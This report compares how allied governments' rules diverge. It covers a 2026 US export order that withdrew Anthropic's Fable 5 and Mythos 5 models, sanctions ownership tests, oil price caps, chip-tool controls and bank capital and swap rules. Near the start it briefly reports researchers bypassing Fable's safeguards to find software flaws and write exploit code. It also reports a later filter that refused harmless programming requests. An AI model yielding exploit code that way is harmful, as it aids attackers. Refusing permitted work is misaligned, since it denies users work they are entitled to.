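In June 2026, a US order to Anthropic led to the worldwide withdrawal of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

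On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. The company needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not US permanent residents, who don't count as foreign under the export rules.

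Developers can separate customers by country, but this order defined foreigners by citizenship and residence status. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users, including those in the United States.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including some from other companies, could do the same, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. But the official case is hard to judge because the government's letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), gave no details of its concern.

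The order made no exception for allies. The British government spent the following weekend asking for one, but the answer was "zero chance", according to a single unnamed source (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but this gave Britain no say in the withdrawal.

The EU lost its offer of access to Mythos days after Anthropic made it, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes how Brussels then had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company. Politicians and other prominent figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure"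 that their countries needed to control better, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that within a week, more than 100 American and allied security experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions.

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions qualified, and Chatham House notes that all of them were American. An American electricity company on the list could therefore use Mythos to search its systems for flaws, while a British or German one could not. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners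 at the government's request.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. It has regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, but an order against foreigners everywhere was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Mayer Brown adds that the department had consistently not treated the remote use of cloud software as an export, and had published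 three opinions to that effect between 2009 and 2014.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best argument for the government, that access might amount to handing over the technology because a foreign company could distil its own model from Fable's answers. The essay replies that the export rules already face a similar problem with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet showing a foreigner that version does not count as an export. The comparison is reasonable, although distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a model's abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the order ended.

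Whatever the order's legal merits, an authority saw what it considered a serious risk and dealt with it within days, and in that respect the order was the opposite of a safety gap. But the authority answered only to Americans, and its decision took a defensive tool from allies as well as a possible weapon from attackers. GovAI, whose study mentions the episode, suggests that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

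The settlement also produced a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable users worldwide got the filter, along with more refusals of harmless programming requests. Under the settlement, Anthropic also promised the US government early access to its most capable models for testing, prompt warnings about serious ways around its safeguards, and its threat reports before publication. These promises don't require Anthropic to tell allied governments anything.

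## What happened when allies' sanctions and export controls did not match?

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was an export control that one ally imposed alone. Allies have had similar trouble with older goods for decades. Export controls require a company to get a licence before it sells certain things abroad, and sanctions forbid people and companies from dealing with named targets. Allies often agree on the purpose of these measures but write and enforce them separately.

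Sanctions are an imperfect comparison for frontier AI, because a sanctioned oligarch is actively trying to get around the rules and most AI developers aren't. Sanctions probably show how much harm a mismatch between allies' rules can do when somebody is determined to exploit it.

### Who owns a sanctioned company?

A sanctions list names people and companies, but a listed person may own other companies that aren't on it. The US, the UK and the EU all extend their sanctions to such companies. They use different tests of ownership, which OFAC and OFSI's *U.S. and UK Economic Sanctions Authorities* (2026) and guidance from the Council of the EU (2024) set out:

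- **US:** The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) covers a company if listed people own 50% or more of it, and adds their stakes together. Control without ownership doesn't count.
- **UK:** The Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) covers a company if one listed person holds more than 50% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or could otherwise get the company to do what he wants. It generally doesn't add up different people's stakes unless they have a joint arrangement.
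- **EU:** The test is 50% or more, with stakes added together. The EU also covers companies that a listed person controls, and gives eight examples of control. A company can try to prove that it is independent.

Suppose that Anna and Boris are on all three lists and have no arrangement with each other.

| Company | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Boris hold 26% each, and neither has control | Frozen | Not frozen | Frozen, in principle |
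| Anna holds 20% and can appoint most of the directors | Not frozen | Frozen | Frozen, unless the company rebuts it |
| Anna holds exactly 50%, without control | Frozen | Not frozen | Frozen, in principle |

The two stakes in the first company add up to 52%. A bank in New York must freeze the company's money, while a bank in London may lend to it. With the second company, the London bank must freeze the money and the New York bank may lend.

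The UK government's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a founder who transferred all his shares to three associates but kept a deed that lets him replace most of the company's directors at any time. He has not used this power since he was sanctioned, but British sanctions still apply to the company because he could use it. The American test is based only on ownership, so it would not cover the company if the transfers were genuine.

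Each country's test covers some companies that the other's misses, so a company that needs banks in both London and New York has to pass both. The gap arises when a company needs banks in only one of the two cities. Even then, US sanctions apply to some foreign business, because payments that pass through the US must comply with them. The London bank could lend to Anna and Boris's company in pounds but would run a legal risk if it lent in dollars.

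Ropes & Gray's *OFAC and OFSI Publish Joint Comparative Guidance on U.S. and UK Sanctions* (2026) calls ownership and control the area where American and British sanctions differ most. In 2024 the EU tried to reduce such differences by changing its ownership test from "more than 50%" to "50% or more". This matched the American test but, as the law firm Pinsent Masons pointed out, moved the EU further from the British one.

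The UK may follow. In February 2026 it was considering both a threshold of "50% or more" and adding listed owners' stakes together, and in July its test was still under review, according to Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026). The same bulletin gives the American threshold as more than 50%, which wrongly excludes a company that a listed person owns exactly half of. If a specialist law firm can make that mistake, an ordinary exporter can too.

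A wider test also burdens firms. They can add up ownership percentages from a shareholder register, but it is much harder to work out what an oligarch could make a company do if he chose. British firms told OFSI that they pay for outside legal advice and extra checks, and delay decisions. They can be fined even if they had no reason to suspect a breach, and the UK government suspects that some turn away legitimate customers as a result.

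The official comparison doesn't estimate how many companies fall between the tests, so the cost of this mismatch is unknown.

### The rule that lasted six weeks

The US Commerce and Treasury departments also use different tests for whether restrictions on a company cover its subsidiaries. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Unlike Treasury sanctions, a listing didn't automatically extend to a legally separate subsidiary.

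BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which covered any company at least 50% owned by listed parties. Baker McKenzie's *BIS issues one year suspension of new Affiliates Rule* notes that it went further than the Treasury's rule, because the strictest licensing requirement applied when several owners faced different ones.

The Affiliates Rule lasted until 9 November. The US then suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending new export controls on rare earths, according to the National Law Review's *BIS issues one year suspension Affiliates Rule expansion*. Shortly before the year was up, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing talks on a broader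 deal with China, according to Kharon's *BIS 50 percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*.

In December 2026, therefore, a seller doesn't need a licence to supply a Chinese company merely because an Entity List company owns 60% of it. The seller still needs one if it knows that the goods will end up with the parent.

An ally that had copied the Affiliates Rule in October 2025 would have had stricter controls than the US by mid-November. Its exporters would have lost sales to American competitors because of a trade deal their government had no part in.

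### The Russian oil price cap

After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries, the EU and Australia wanted to reduce Russia's oil income without causing a world shortage. In December 2022 they agreed on a price cap, which let their companies ship, insure or finance Russian crude for buyers in other countries only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* explains that they expected this to work because one group of mostly Western insurers covered 90% of vessels, so it was hard to move oil without them.

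For more than two and a half years, the allies all had the same cap of $60 a barrel, but Russia still sold crude above it. Babina, Hilgenstock and colleagues examined customs invoices from the cap's first four weeks and found that Russian crude sold for about a quarter above the cap on average, and for $82 from Pacific ports (gCaptain's *Russia sold oil far above price cap, researchers say*). Selling above the cap was legal if no allied company was involved. But the Kyiv School of Economics found that in early 2023 nearly all the crude leaving Kozmino, a Russian Pacific port, sold for far more than $60, and that more than half of the shipments used G7 services, according to gCaptain's *Researchers suspect widespread violations of Russian oil price in Asia*.

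Janet Yellen, then the US treasury secretary, said that as far as officials could tell, sales involving Western companies were below the cap. Argus, which reports on energy prices, found tankers linked to Greek and other European firms still loading at Russian ports when oil prices were above the cap. The evidence from the invoices and the ports is stronger than Yellen's assurance, because shippers relied largely on their customers' paperwork for the oil's price. Since the allies had set identical caps, these breaches came from weak enforcement rather than divergence.

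The allies' price caps on Russian oil diverged in 2025. In July, the EU decided to set its cap at 15% below the average market price (Reuters, *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap*, 2025). The EU and the UK lowered their caps to $47.60 a barrel that September and to $44.10 in February 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *EU and UK announce aligned reduction of the Russian oil price cap*, 2026). The US had not lowered its cap by January 2026 (*EU tightens Russian oil sanctions with lowered price cap*, 2026).

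An American insurer could therefore cover a cargo that cost $52 a barrel, while a London insurer could not. Both could cover a cargo at $44 a barrel, and neither could cover one at $70.

How much this mattered depended on the price of oil. The EU set its cap 15% below the average price, so a cap of $44.10 implies an average of about $52 in the months before January 2026. An ordinary cargo of Russian crude was therefore priced between the two caps. But most of the relevant insurers and tankers were European, so Russia couldn't easily replace them with American ones. And although the US had the higher cap, it imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, in October 2025.

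By the summer of 2026 oil was much more expensive, and the formula could have raised the European cap. CE Report's *Brussels prepares 21st sanctions package* describes a debate about a cap of up to $75, which implies an average price of about $88. The EU instead froze its cap at $44.10 until July 2027, according to White & Case's *EU adopts 21st sanctions package against Russia* (2026). Oil at $88 a barrel is above both a $44.10 cap and a $60 cap, so the difference between them hardly matters at that price.

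A European source told Agence Europe that the lower cap was highly effective, citing a 30% fall in Russia's revenue in 2025 and a further 10% in early 2026. These declines are weak evidence, because Russia's revenue also falls when oil gets cheaper. In October 2026, with the European cap unchanged, Russia earned €352 million a day from seaborne crude, the most in any month since at least January 2022, according to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026).

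Kilian, Rapson and Schipper (2024) tried to separate the effects of the price cap from those of the embargo, under which Western countries stopped buying most Russian oil themselves. They estimate that the embargo forced Russia to accept $32 a barrel less for its main crude in March 2023 than in January 2022. Nearly half of that drop was the cost of shipping the oil further, mainly to India, and the other $17 came from Indian buyers' stronger bargaining position. The embargo alone therefore explains the whole discount.

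Wickenden also shows how much of the trade is now out of the allies' reach. In October 2026, 60% of Russia's seaborne oil travelled on sanctioned "shadow" tankers, whose owners and insurers are outside the coalition, and another 3% on shadow tankers not yet sanctioned. Companies in allied countries owned or insured the ships that carried the remaining 37%.

Even if the US adopted the lower cap, the change would directly affect only some of that 37%. The figure includes refined products, which have separate caps, so it doesn't show how many cargoes broke the rules. But if crude was selling for anything like $88, it's hard to believe that every seller on an allied ship accepted half that price.

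Some Russian oil also reaches sanctioning countries as refined products. In October, refineries in India, Turkey and Brunei that process Russian crude sold them €1.6 billion of oil products. Identical price caps would not stop this trade, though the allies could restrict their own imports, as the EU has tried to do.

### Chipmaking equipment

Five companies make most of the advanced machines used to manufacture computer chips: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. No single government can therefore keep the machines from China. ASML matters most for lithography, which uses light to print a circuit's pattern on silicon. Its best machines use extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The dispute is mostly about the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV)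 light. Immersion DUV machines project the light through a layer of water, which lets them print finer patterns than "dry" DUV machines.

The three governments controlled different things at different times:

| In force | Government | What it restricted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | American tools for advanced chips, and Americans' support for advanced Chinese factories | Many tools that foreign companies made abroad |
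| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment | Support by Japanese engineers on the American model |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's newer immersion machines | Older immersion machines and all dry ones |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Two older immersion models | Dry machines |
| December 2024 | US | 24 more types of tools, 140 more companies, and many foreign-made tools | Most tools from Japan and the Netherlands, which it exempted |

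Japan's controls began more than nine months after the American ones, and the Dutch controls almost eleven months after. Employees of the same company could also face different rules. In October 2022 ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but the American rule did not apply to their Dutch colleagues.

In October 2025, after a long investigation, a bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives reported that inconsistent rules had let non-American toolmakers sell to some Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not supply. Chinese chipmakers had legally bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*.

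*Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, says that ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines to China in 2024, and most of its dry ones in both 2023 and 2024. Governments had banned sales of the advanced immersion machines only to particular Chinese companies, so other Chinese companies could keep buying them. The committee wanted the US and its allies to replace such bans with countrywide ones.

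The $38 billion in sales does not measure the effect of allied divergence. Sales grew by about $15 billion from about $23 billion in 2022, a 66% increase, for several reasons. Many of the machines were for older kinds of chip, which no ally had tried to stop China from making. ASML said at the time that many of its Chinese sales in 2023 were old orders it had been unable to fill earlier. The committee also criticised its own government because BIS had put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List in 2020 and then granted licences to supply it.

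Divergence between allies' controls doesn't explain most of the trade in chip equipment with China. If it had been the main cause, American companies should have depended on China much less than their foreign competitors did. Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) gives the House panel's figures for 2024. China provided up to 44% of revenue at Japan's Tokyo Electron, but 36% at both the Dutch company ASML and the American company Applied Materials. Divergence did move some sales from American companies to foreign ones, and it probably let China buy some machines that it could not otherwise have had.

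Mark Dougherty, who runs Tokyo Electron's American business, responded that sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules, and that he would welcome more coordination between the American and Japanese governments. Toolmakers have a commercial interest in such coordination. American companies lose sales when only their own government restricts exports, and Japanese companies would rather have a single agreed rule than repeated pressure from Washington.

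Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025) reported that witnesses at a hearing that November blamed both insufficient allied controls and a staff shortage at BIS. Better coordination would help only with the allied controls. Diversion through non-allied countries was probably a smaller problem for lithography machines than for oil, because each machine is about the size of a bus and needs the maker's engineers to install it.

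### Toshiba, Kongsberg and an ally that didn't check

During the Cold War, Western countries and Japan coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee in Paris. Its members agreed by consensus on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, so each member enforced the lists itself.

Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped eight large computer-guided milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The machines could shape submarine propellers, and a more precise propeller is quieter and harder to detect. CoCom's rules banned the sale, but Japanese officials approved the export after Toshiba Machine told them it was shipping a much simpler model.

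No government had discovered the deception when Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a trading company involved in the deal, reported it to CoCom in December 1985. Japan's trade ministry questioned Toshiba Machine and believed its denial. Japanese police made arrests only in 1987, after the Americans had pressed the case, and by then it was too late to prosecute the most important shipments. A court fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000, for its part in a deal worth about $17 million. Two employees received suspended prison sentences.

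Congress punished the companies much more severely. In 1988 it banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies. Japan increased its own penalties and hired more export inspectors.

It is still unclear how much harm the sale did. American officials blamed it for quieter Soviet submarines, but some of those submarines had appeared before the machines arrived.

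In this case, Japan, Norway and the US had agreed to the same export control list, but they differed in how carefully officials checked applications and how much a company risked by lying. The shared list did not protect the US because licensing officials in Tokyo believed what exporters told them.

### The Common High Priority List

The allies' response to Russia's weapons industry is a better example of alignment. Investigators in Ukraine found Western electronics in Russian missiles and drones. In 2023 the US, the EU, the UK and Japan began publishing a shared list of the goods Russia most needed for such weapons. The list has had 50 entries, grouped in tiers, since February 2024. The top tier consists of four kinds of integrated circuit, including processors and memory chips. Lower tiers include bearings, optical parts and machine tools.

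The list works because it uses customs codes, whose first six digits mean the same almost everywhere. Export-control laws describe goods by technical specifications that a customs officer or bank clerk may not understand, and the descriptions differ between countries. The shared codes let banks and port officers in different countries look for the same shipments, even though each country still decides its own licences, penalties and inspections. However, the codes are broad, and one for processors covers both washing-machine chips and missile chips.

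Direct exports of these goods from the four allies to Russia fell to very little, but the Kyiv School of Economics estimated in January 2024 that Russia had still imported $8.77 billion of them in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the invasion. Western companies had made many of these goods, often in Asian factories, and they reached Russia through sellers in China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

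The dollar total understates the controls' effect because it doesn't account for higher prices. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for the same goods sold elsewhere. At those prices, a Russian buyer who spent the same amount in both years would have received only about 53 parts in 2024 for every 100 in 2021. The studies cover different goods and years, so we can't combine them into one estimate, but they suggest that the allies made Russia's weapons more expensive without stopping it from building them.

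Most of the remaining trade was diverted through non-allied countries, though an allied exporter who didn't ask where its distributor was sending the chips also contributed. Little of the trade was due to differences between the four lists, because they were the same. The allies could reduce this trade by checking distributors more carefully or sanctioning foreign intermediaries.

### How much damage can a small difference do?

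The size of a legal difference between allies is a poor guide to its effect. The American ownership test covers companies that a sanctioned person owns half of, while the British test requires more than half. Someone with 51 of a company's 100 shares can therefore sell one and take the company outside the British ownership test at almost no expense, though the British control test may still cover it. The gap between the oil price caps was much larger, at $15.90 a barrel. It could matter when oil sold for $52 but made almost no difference at $88.

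The benefit of a gap between allies' rules also lasts longer for some goods than for others. If the US lowered its oil price cap, the change would affect the next cargo. But a Chinese factory that bought a lithography machine in the summer of 2023, before the Dutch controls began, can use it for many years, so an eleven-month delay between allies can have effects long after their rules match.

The target of the restrictions can exploit a mismatch only if switching to the more lenient ally is also practical. A Chinese chipmaker could replace some American tools with Japanese ones, since Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research. When Europe lowered its price cap on Russian oil, Russia had no American tanker fleet to switch to and used shadow tankers instead.

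None of these studies isolates the effect of allied divergence. The evidence is strongest for chipmaking equipment, where foreign companies legally sold to customers that American companies had to refuse. For oil and weapons parts, weak enforcement and trade through non-allied countries weakened the restrictions much more than allied divergence did.

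## What happened when allies' financial rules did not match?

The evidence on banks is better than the evidence on sanctions and export controls, because supervisors have recorded for decades which banks lent to whom and under which country's rules. Banks are also a closer comparison for AI developers, since most of them want to obey the law, but as cheaply as possible.

### Capital requirements and the Basel accords

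A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which it doesn't have to pay back. If a bank has lent $100 million, using $92 million from depositors and $8 million from shareholders, it can lose $8 million before the depositors are at risk. A capital requirement sets a minimum for capital as a share of the bank's assets, weighted by their riskiness. Shareholders' money usually costs a bank more than deposits do, so banks in a country with a low requirement can undercut their foreign competitors. In the 1980s American and British regulators wanted safer banks but worried that their banks would lose business, especially to Japanese ones. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from the main rich countries, agreed on a common minimum of 8%.

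Banks could meet the agreement's terms fairly easily. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, note that the committee set the minimum close to the ratios banks already had and defined capital so that banks in different countries could comply without raising much new money.

The Basel accords aren't legally binding. Each country writes the standards into its own law and may set higher ones, an approach called minimum harmonisation.

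### The leak in British bank regulation

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank. These minimums ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 10.8%, while most other countries applied 8% to every bank.

The FSA's capital requirements covered British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, which are separate companies. They didn't cover foreign banks' British branches, which are legally part of the bank abroad and follow its home country's capital rules. A company in Manchester could therefore borrow from a bank that had to hold 11% capital or from a foreign branch that had to hold 8%.

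Aiyar and colleagues used confidential data on 104 regulated banks and 173 foreign branches to study the 132 times the FSA changed a bank's requirement. They looked only at loans to businesses outside finance.

When the FSA raised a bank's capital requirement by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 percentage points over about a year. The banks mostly adjusted by lending less rather than by raising more capital.

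To find out whether branches filled the gap, the researchers compared each branch with regulated banks that lent to the same industries. They used only changes in those banks' lending that resulted from new capital requirements, since lending can also fall because businesses want fewer loans. For every 1% that the requirements cut from the regulated banks' lending growth, the branches' lending growth rose by about 3%.

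That doesn't mean the branches lent more than the regulated banks had cut. An average branch lent £630 million a quarter and an average regulated bank £9.5 billion, though there were more branches. The share of the cut that the branches replaced was roughly:

3 × (0.63 ÷ 9.5) × (173 ÷ 104) ≈ 0.33

If a new requirement led regulated banks to lend £900 million less, foreign branches would have lent about £300 million more.

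The estimate is fairly convincing because the FSA's reviews concentrated on how a bank was organised and how it reported to managers, and changes in requirements had almost no connection with recent loan losses. If the FSA had raised requirements for banks whose loans were going bad, the estimate would be unreliable, because those banks would have cut lending anyway. Aiyar and colleagues accept that they can't definitively rule this out.

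The one-third figure comes from a single country with an unusually large number of foreign banks, in a decade without a recession. It probably understates the total leakage, because it leaves out loans from abroad and money that companies raised by selling bonds. But the FSA usually changed the requirement for one bank at a time. A bank that faces a higher requirement alone may cut its lending more than it would if its competitors faced the same increase.

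Whether the leak of lending to foreign branches made anyone less safe depends on the requirement's purpose. The FSA mainly wanted each bank to be sound, and a loan that moved to a foreign branch didn't undermine that. But if a regulator raises requirements to cool a lending boom, the leak cancels a third of the effect. Frontier AI rules have the same two kinds of purpose. A rule that requires a developer to protect its model's weights still works if some customers go elsewhere, but a rule meant to keep a dangerous ability off the market fails if a foreign developer supplies it.

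Some banking groups had both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain. In early results, Aiyar and colleagues found that these groups moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch when the subsidiary's requirement changed, and that this effect was larger than the leak between unrelated banks. Moving business within a company is presumably easier than winning it from a competitor.

### Do strict rules send banks abroad?

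Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied many more countries in less detail. They measured how fast banks from 26 countries increased their loans and other investments in 120 countries from 1996 to 2007. They compared this growth with the strictness of bank rules in the banks' home countries and in the countries where they invested, adjusting for factors such as income, distance and a common language. Their information on the rules came from three worldwide surveys of regulators.

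Money tended to flow from strict countries to lenient ones. When a country's capital rules were one standard deviation stricter (a typical difference between countries), its banks' business abroad grew 1.05 percentage points faster a year, and foreign banks' business there grew 0.77 points slower. These effects are substantial, since average growth was 2.9% a year. In separate data on 301 large banks, those from strict countries were also more likely to have a subsidiary or branch in a lenient one.

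The pattern was stronger when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Lenient rules alone weren't enough to attract banks. This eases concern about a global race to the bottom more than concern about allies, because it suggests that arbitrage is easiest between countries whose legal systems businesses already trust.

Houston and colleagues can't be sure whether bank rules drive foreign lending or the reverse, since a government may change its rules because foreign money is arriving or leaving. They tried to address this by predicting each country's rules from features such as its latitude, its ethnic diversity and how long it had been independent. The results held up, but it's hard to believe that those features affect foreign lending only through bank regulation. The study also measures where the money went, which doesn't show whether the loans were dangerous.

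In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Karolyi and Taboada (2015) studied 916 cross-border bank takeovers from 1995 to 2012. They found that buyers also tended to come from countries with stronger rules than the target banks' home countries. Karolyi later wrote that some forms of regulatory arbitrage may not be a cause for concern. For example, a strictly regulated bank could bring better habits to the bank it buys.

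In *When the cat's away the mice will play*, Ongena, Popov and Udell (2013) tested whether the rules banks face at home make their lending abroad more cautious or riskier. They studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where western banks owned most of the banking industry. Nearly all the foreign banks operated through subsidiaries, which the host country regulated, so in theory the rules at home shouldn't have mattered.

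The researchers compared towns within the same country. One Czech town might depend mostly on a bank with an Austrian parent and another on a bank with a Belgian parent, although Czech law applied in both. The researchers then checked whether banks from stricter countries were more willing to lend to "opaque" firms, those without audited accounts.

Some home-country rules were linked to less careful lending abroad, particularly restrictions on banks' other activities, such as selling insurance or trading in securities. In a 2011 draft paper, Ongena and colleagues estimated that an opaque firm had a 6.9% lower probability of being refused a loan if its local banks came from a country with fairly tight restrictions rather than fairly loose ones. They found no such difference for firms with audited accounts. The effects were stronger when supervision at home was poor.

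Rules that protected banks from new competitors reduced the risks they took abroad, perhaps because banks with comfortable profits at home had less reason to take risks elsewhere. In the draft, capital requirements made no significant difference on their own. They mattered only for banks with weak supervisors at home, and only under one of three ways of weighting the data. It would therefore be wrong to say that strict rules in general push risk abroad.

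Another weakness of the study is that the researchers didn't know which bank had dealt with which firm. In Kuresaare, an Estonian town where two Swedish banks had three branches in total and a Finnish bank had one, they treated every firm's bank as three-quarters Swedish and one-quarter Finnish. They also didn't observe whether the loans went bad, and a firm without audited accounts may still repay even though it is harder to judge.

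Strict rules can also shrink foreign business instead of moving it. *Post-crisis International Banking* (Ichiue and Lambert, 2016) used a survey of rules aimed at banks' international operations. It found that changes in regulation could account for about half the fall in foreign bank lending relative to GDP between 2007 and 2013, and that rules in the banks' home countries mattered more than those in the host countries. This result may differ from those of the earlier studies because a rule about a bank's foreign operations still applies abroad, so the bank gains little by going there.

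### AIG and the borrowed safety of a French bank

Companies can also stay where they are and change the legal category of what they do. This is definitional arbitrage, and the American insurance group AIG is a famous example.

AIG had a subsidiary called AIG Financial Products, which ran much of its business from London. It sold credit default swaps, which are promises to cover a customer's losses if borrowers don't repay. Many of the customers were European banks that mainly wanted to hold less capital. A simplified deal worked like this:

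1. A European bank had lent €1 billion to companies. The 1988 Basel accord counted such loans at their full value, so the bank needed 8% of €1 billion, or €80 million, in capital.
2. AIG promised to cover any losses on the loans, often through Banque AIG, a bank it owned in France.
3. The accord counted a claim on a bank in a rich country at only a fifth of its value, because such banks seemed unlikely to fail. The European bank could now treat its loans as if Banque AIG owed it the money, and needed only €16 million.
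4. This freed €64 million of capital, enough to support another €800 million of loans to companies.

In practice the swaps usually covered only the safest part of a set of loans, so the saving was smaller. AIG set aside very little money to back the swaps, because its models showed almost no chance of a loss. By the end of 2007, it had sold $527 billion of protection on supposedly very safe debt. Banks, mostly in Europe, had bought $379 billion of that to reduce their capital requirements.

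Several authorities could each see part of this business. American states regulated AIG's insurance companies, but a credit default swap wasn't legally insurance. A federal law from 2000 had exempted most swaps from oversight by securities and futures regulators. French officials supervised Banque AIG. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which specialised in savings banks, supervised the whole group because AIG owned a small savings bank.

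EU law required foreign financial groups to have a supervisor comparable to a European one, and in 2007 European authorities accepted the US Office of Thrift Supervision in that role for AIG. John Reich, who ran the office, later told the official US inquiry into the financial crisis that as late as September 2008 he had no idea how much AIG owed on its swaps. His office had legal power over AIG but understood too little about its most dangerous business, which left a safety gap.

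About $78 billion of swaps on complicated securities, many of them backed by risky American mortgages, did more to bring AIG down than the swaps it had sold to reduce capital requirements. As the securities lost value and AIG's credit rating fell, customers demanded cash that AIG didn't have. It also lost heavily on investments it had made while lending out its insurance companies' securities. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent it $85 billion in September 2008.

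The swaps with European banks caused few losses, but they were another reason to fear AIG's failure. If AIG had collapsed, those banks would suddenly have needed capital for hundreds of billions of dollars of loans.

Divergence contributed less than it may seem. AIG didn't need London to escape American swaps rules, since the US had hardly any. And the capital saving came from a definition the allies shared. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, has criticised the Basel rules for encouraging banks everywhere to make the same mistakes, and the low weight for claims on banks is a good example.

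### Deleting a guarantee

AIG's collapse was one reason Congress decided in 2010 to regulate swaps, including some that American banks' affiliates signed abroad. In July 2013 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), explained which foreign swaps its rules would cover. One important test was whether an American parent company guaranteed the affiliate's debts.

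Suppose a New York bank's London affiliate agreed on an interest-rate swap with a German insurer, in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other a variable one. If the bank guaranteed the swap and the affiliate failed, the insurer could demand payment from the bank. The loss would end up in the United States, so it made sense for the CFTC to require the two sides to use a clearing house, which stands between a buyer and a seller and pays if either defaults.

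American banks responded by removing the guarantee from new swap contracts. Each one was then a deal between two foreign companies, so most of the American rules did not apply to it. The customer, the price and even the traders could stay the same.

The EU had planned similar rules, but its first clearing requirement began only in June 2016, more than three years after the American one. In the meantime, neither side's law required the London affiliate and the German insurer to clear their swap, a gap due entirely to the difference in timing.

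Reuters reported in 2015 that about 95% of trading in certain American swaps markets had disappeared in less than two years. This happened partly because guarantees were removed and partly because foreign banks were avoiding American trading platforms.

A parent bank may rescue an affiliate even if it has no legal duty to, so the risk can stay in the United States without a guarantee, though the banks could argue otherwise. A regulator that looks only at the contract would miss this kind of risk. In late 2007 Citigroup took back $49 billion of assets from investment funds that it hadn't promised to save, partly to protect its reputation.

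The CFTC tried several fixes. In November 2013 its staff said that American rules covered swaps that people in the United States regularly arranged for a foreign affiliate. Banks objected, the agency repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the staff withdrew the advice in 2020. A rule from May 2016 was more successful. It required collateral for swaps that don't go through a clearing house and treated a foreign affiliate as American in many respects if the US parent included it in the group's accounts. This rule was harder to avoid because leaving a large subsidiary out of a bank's accounts is much more difficult than removing a guarantee.

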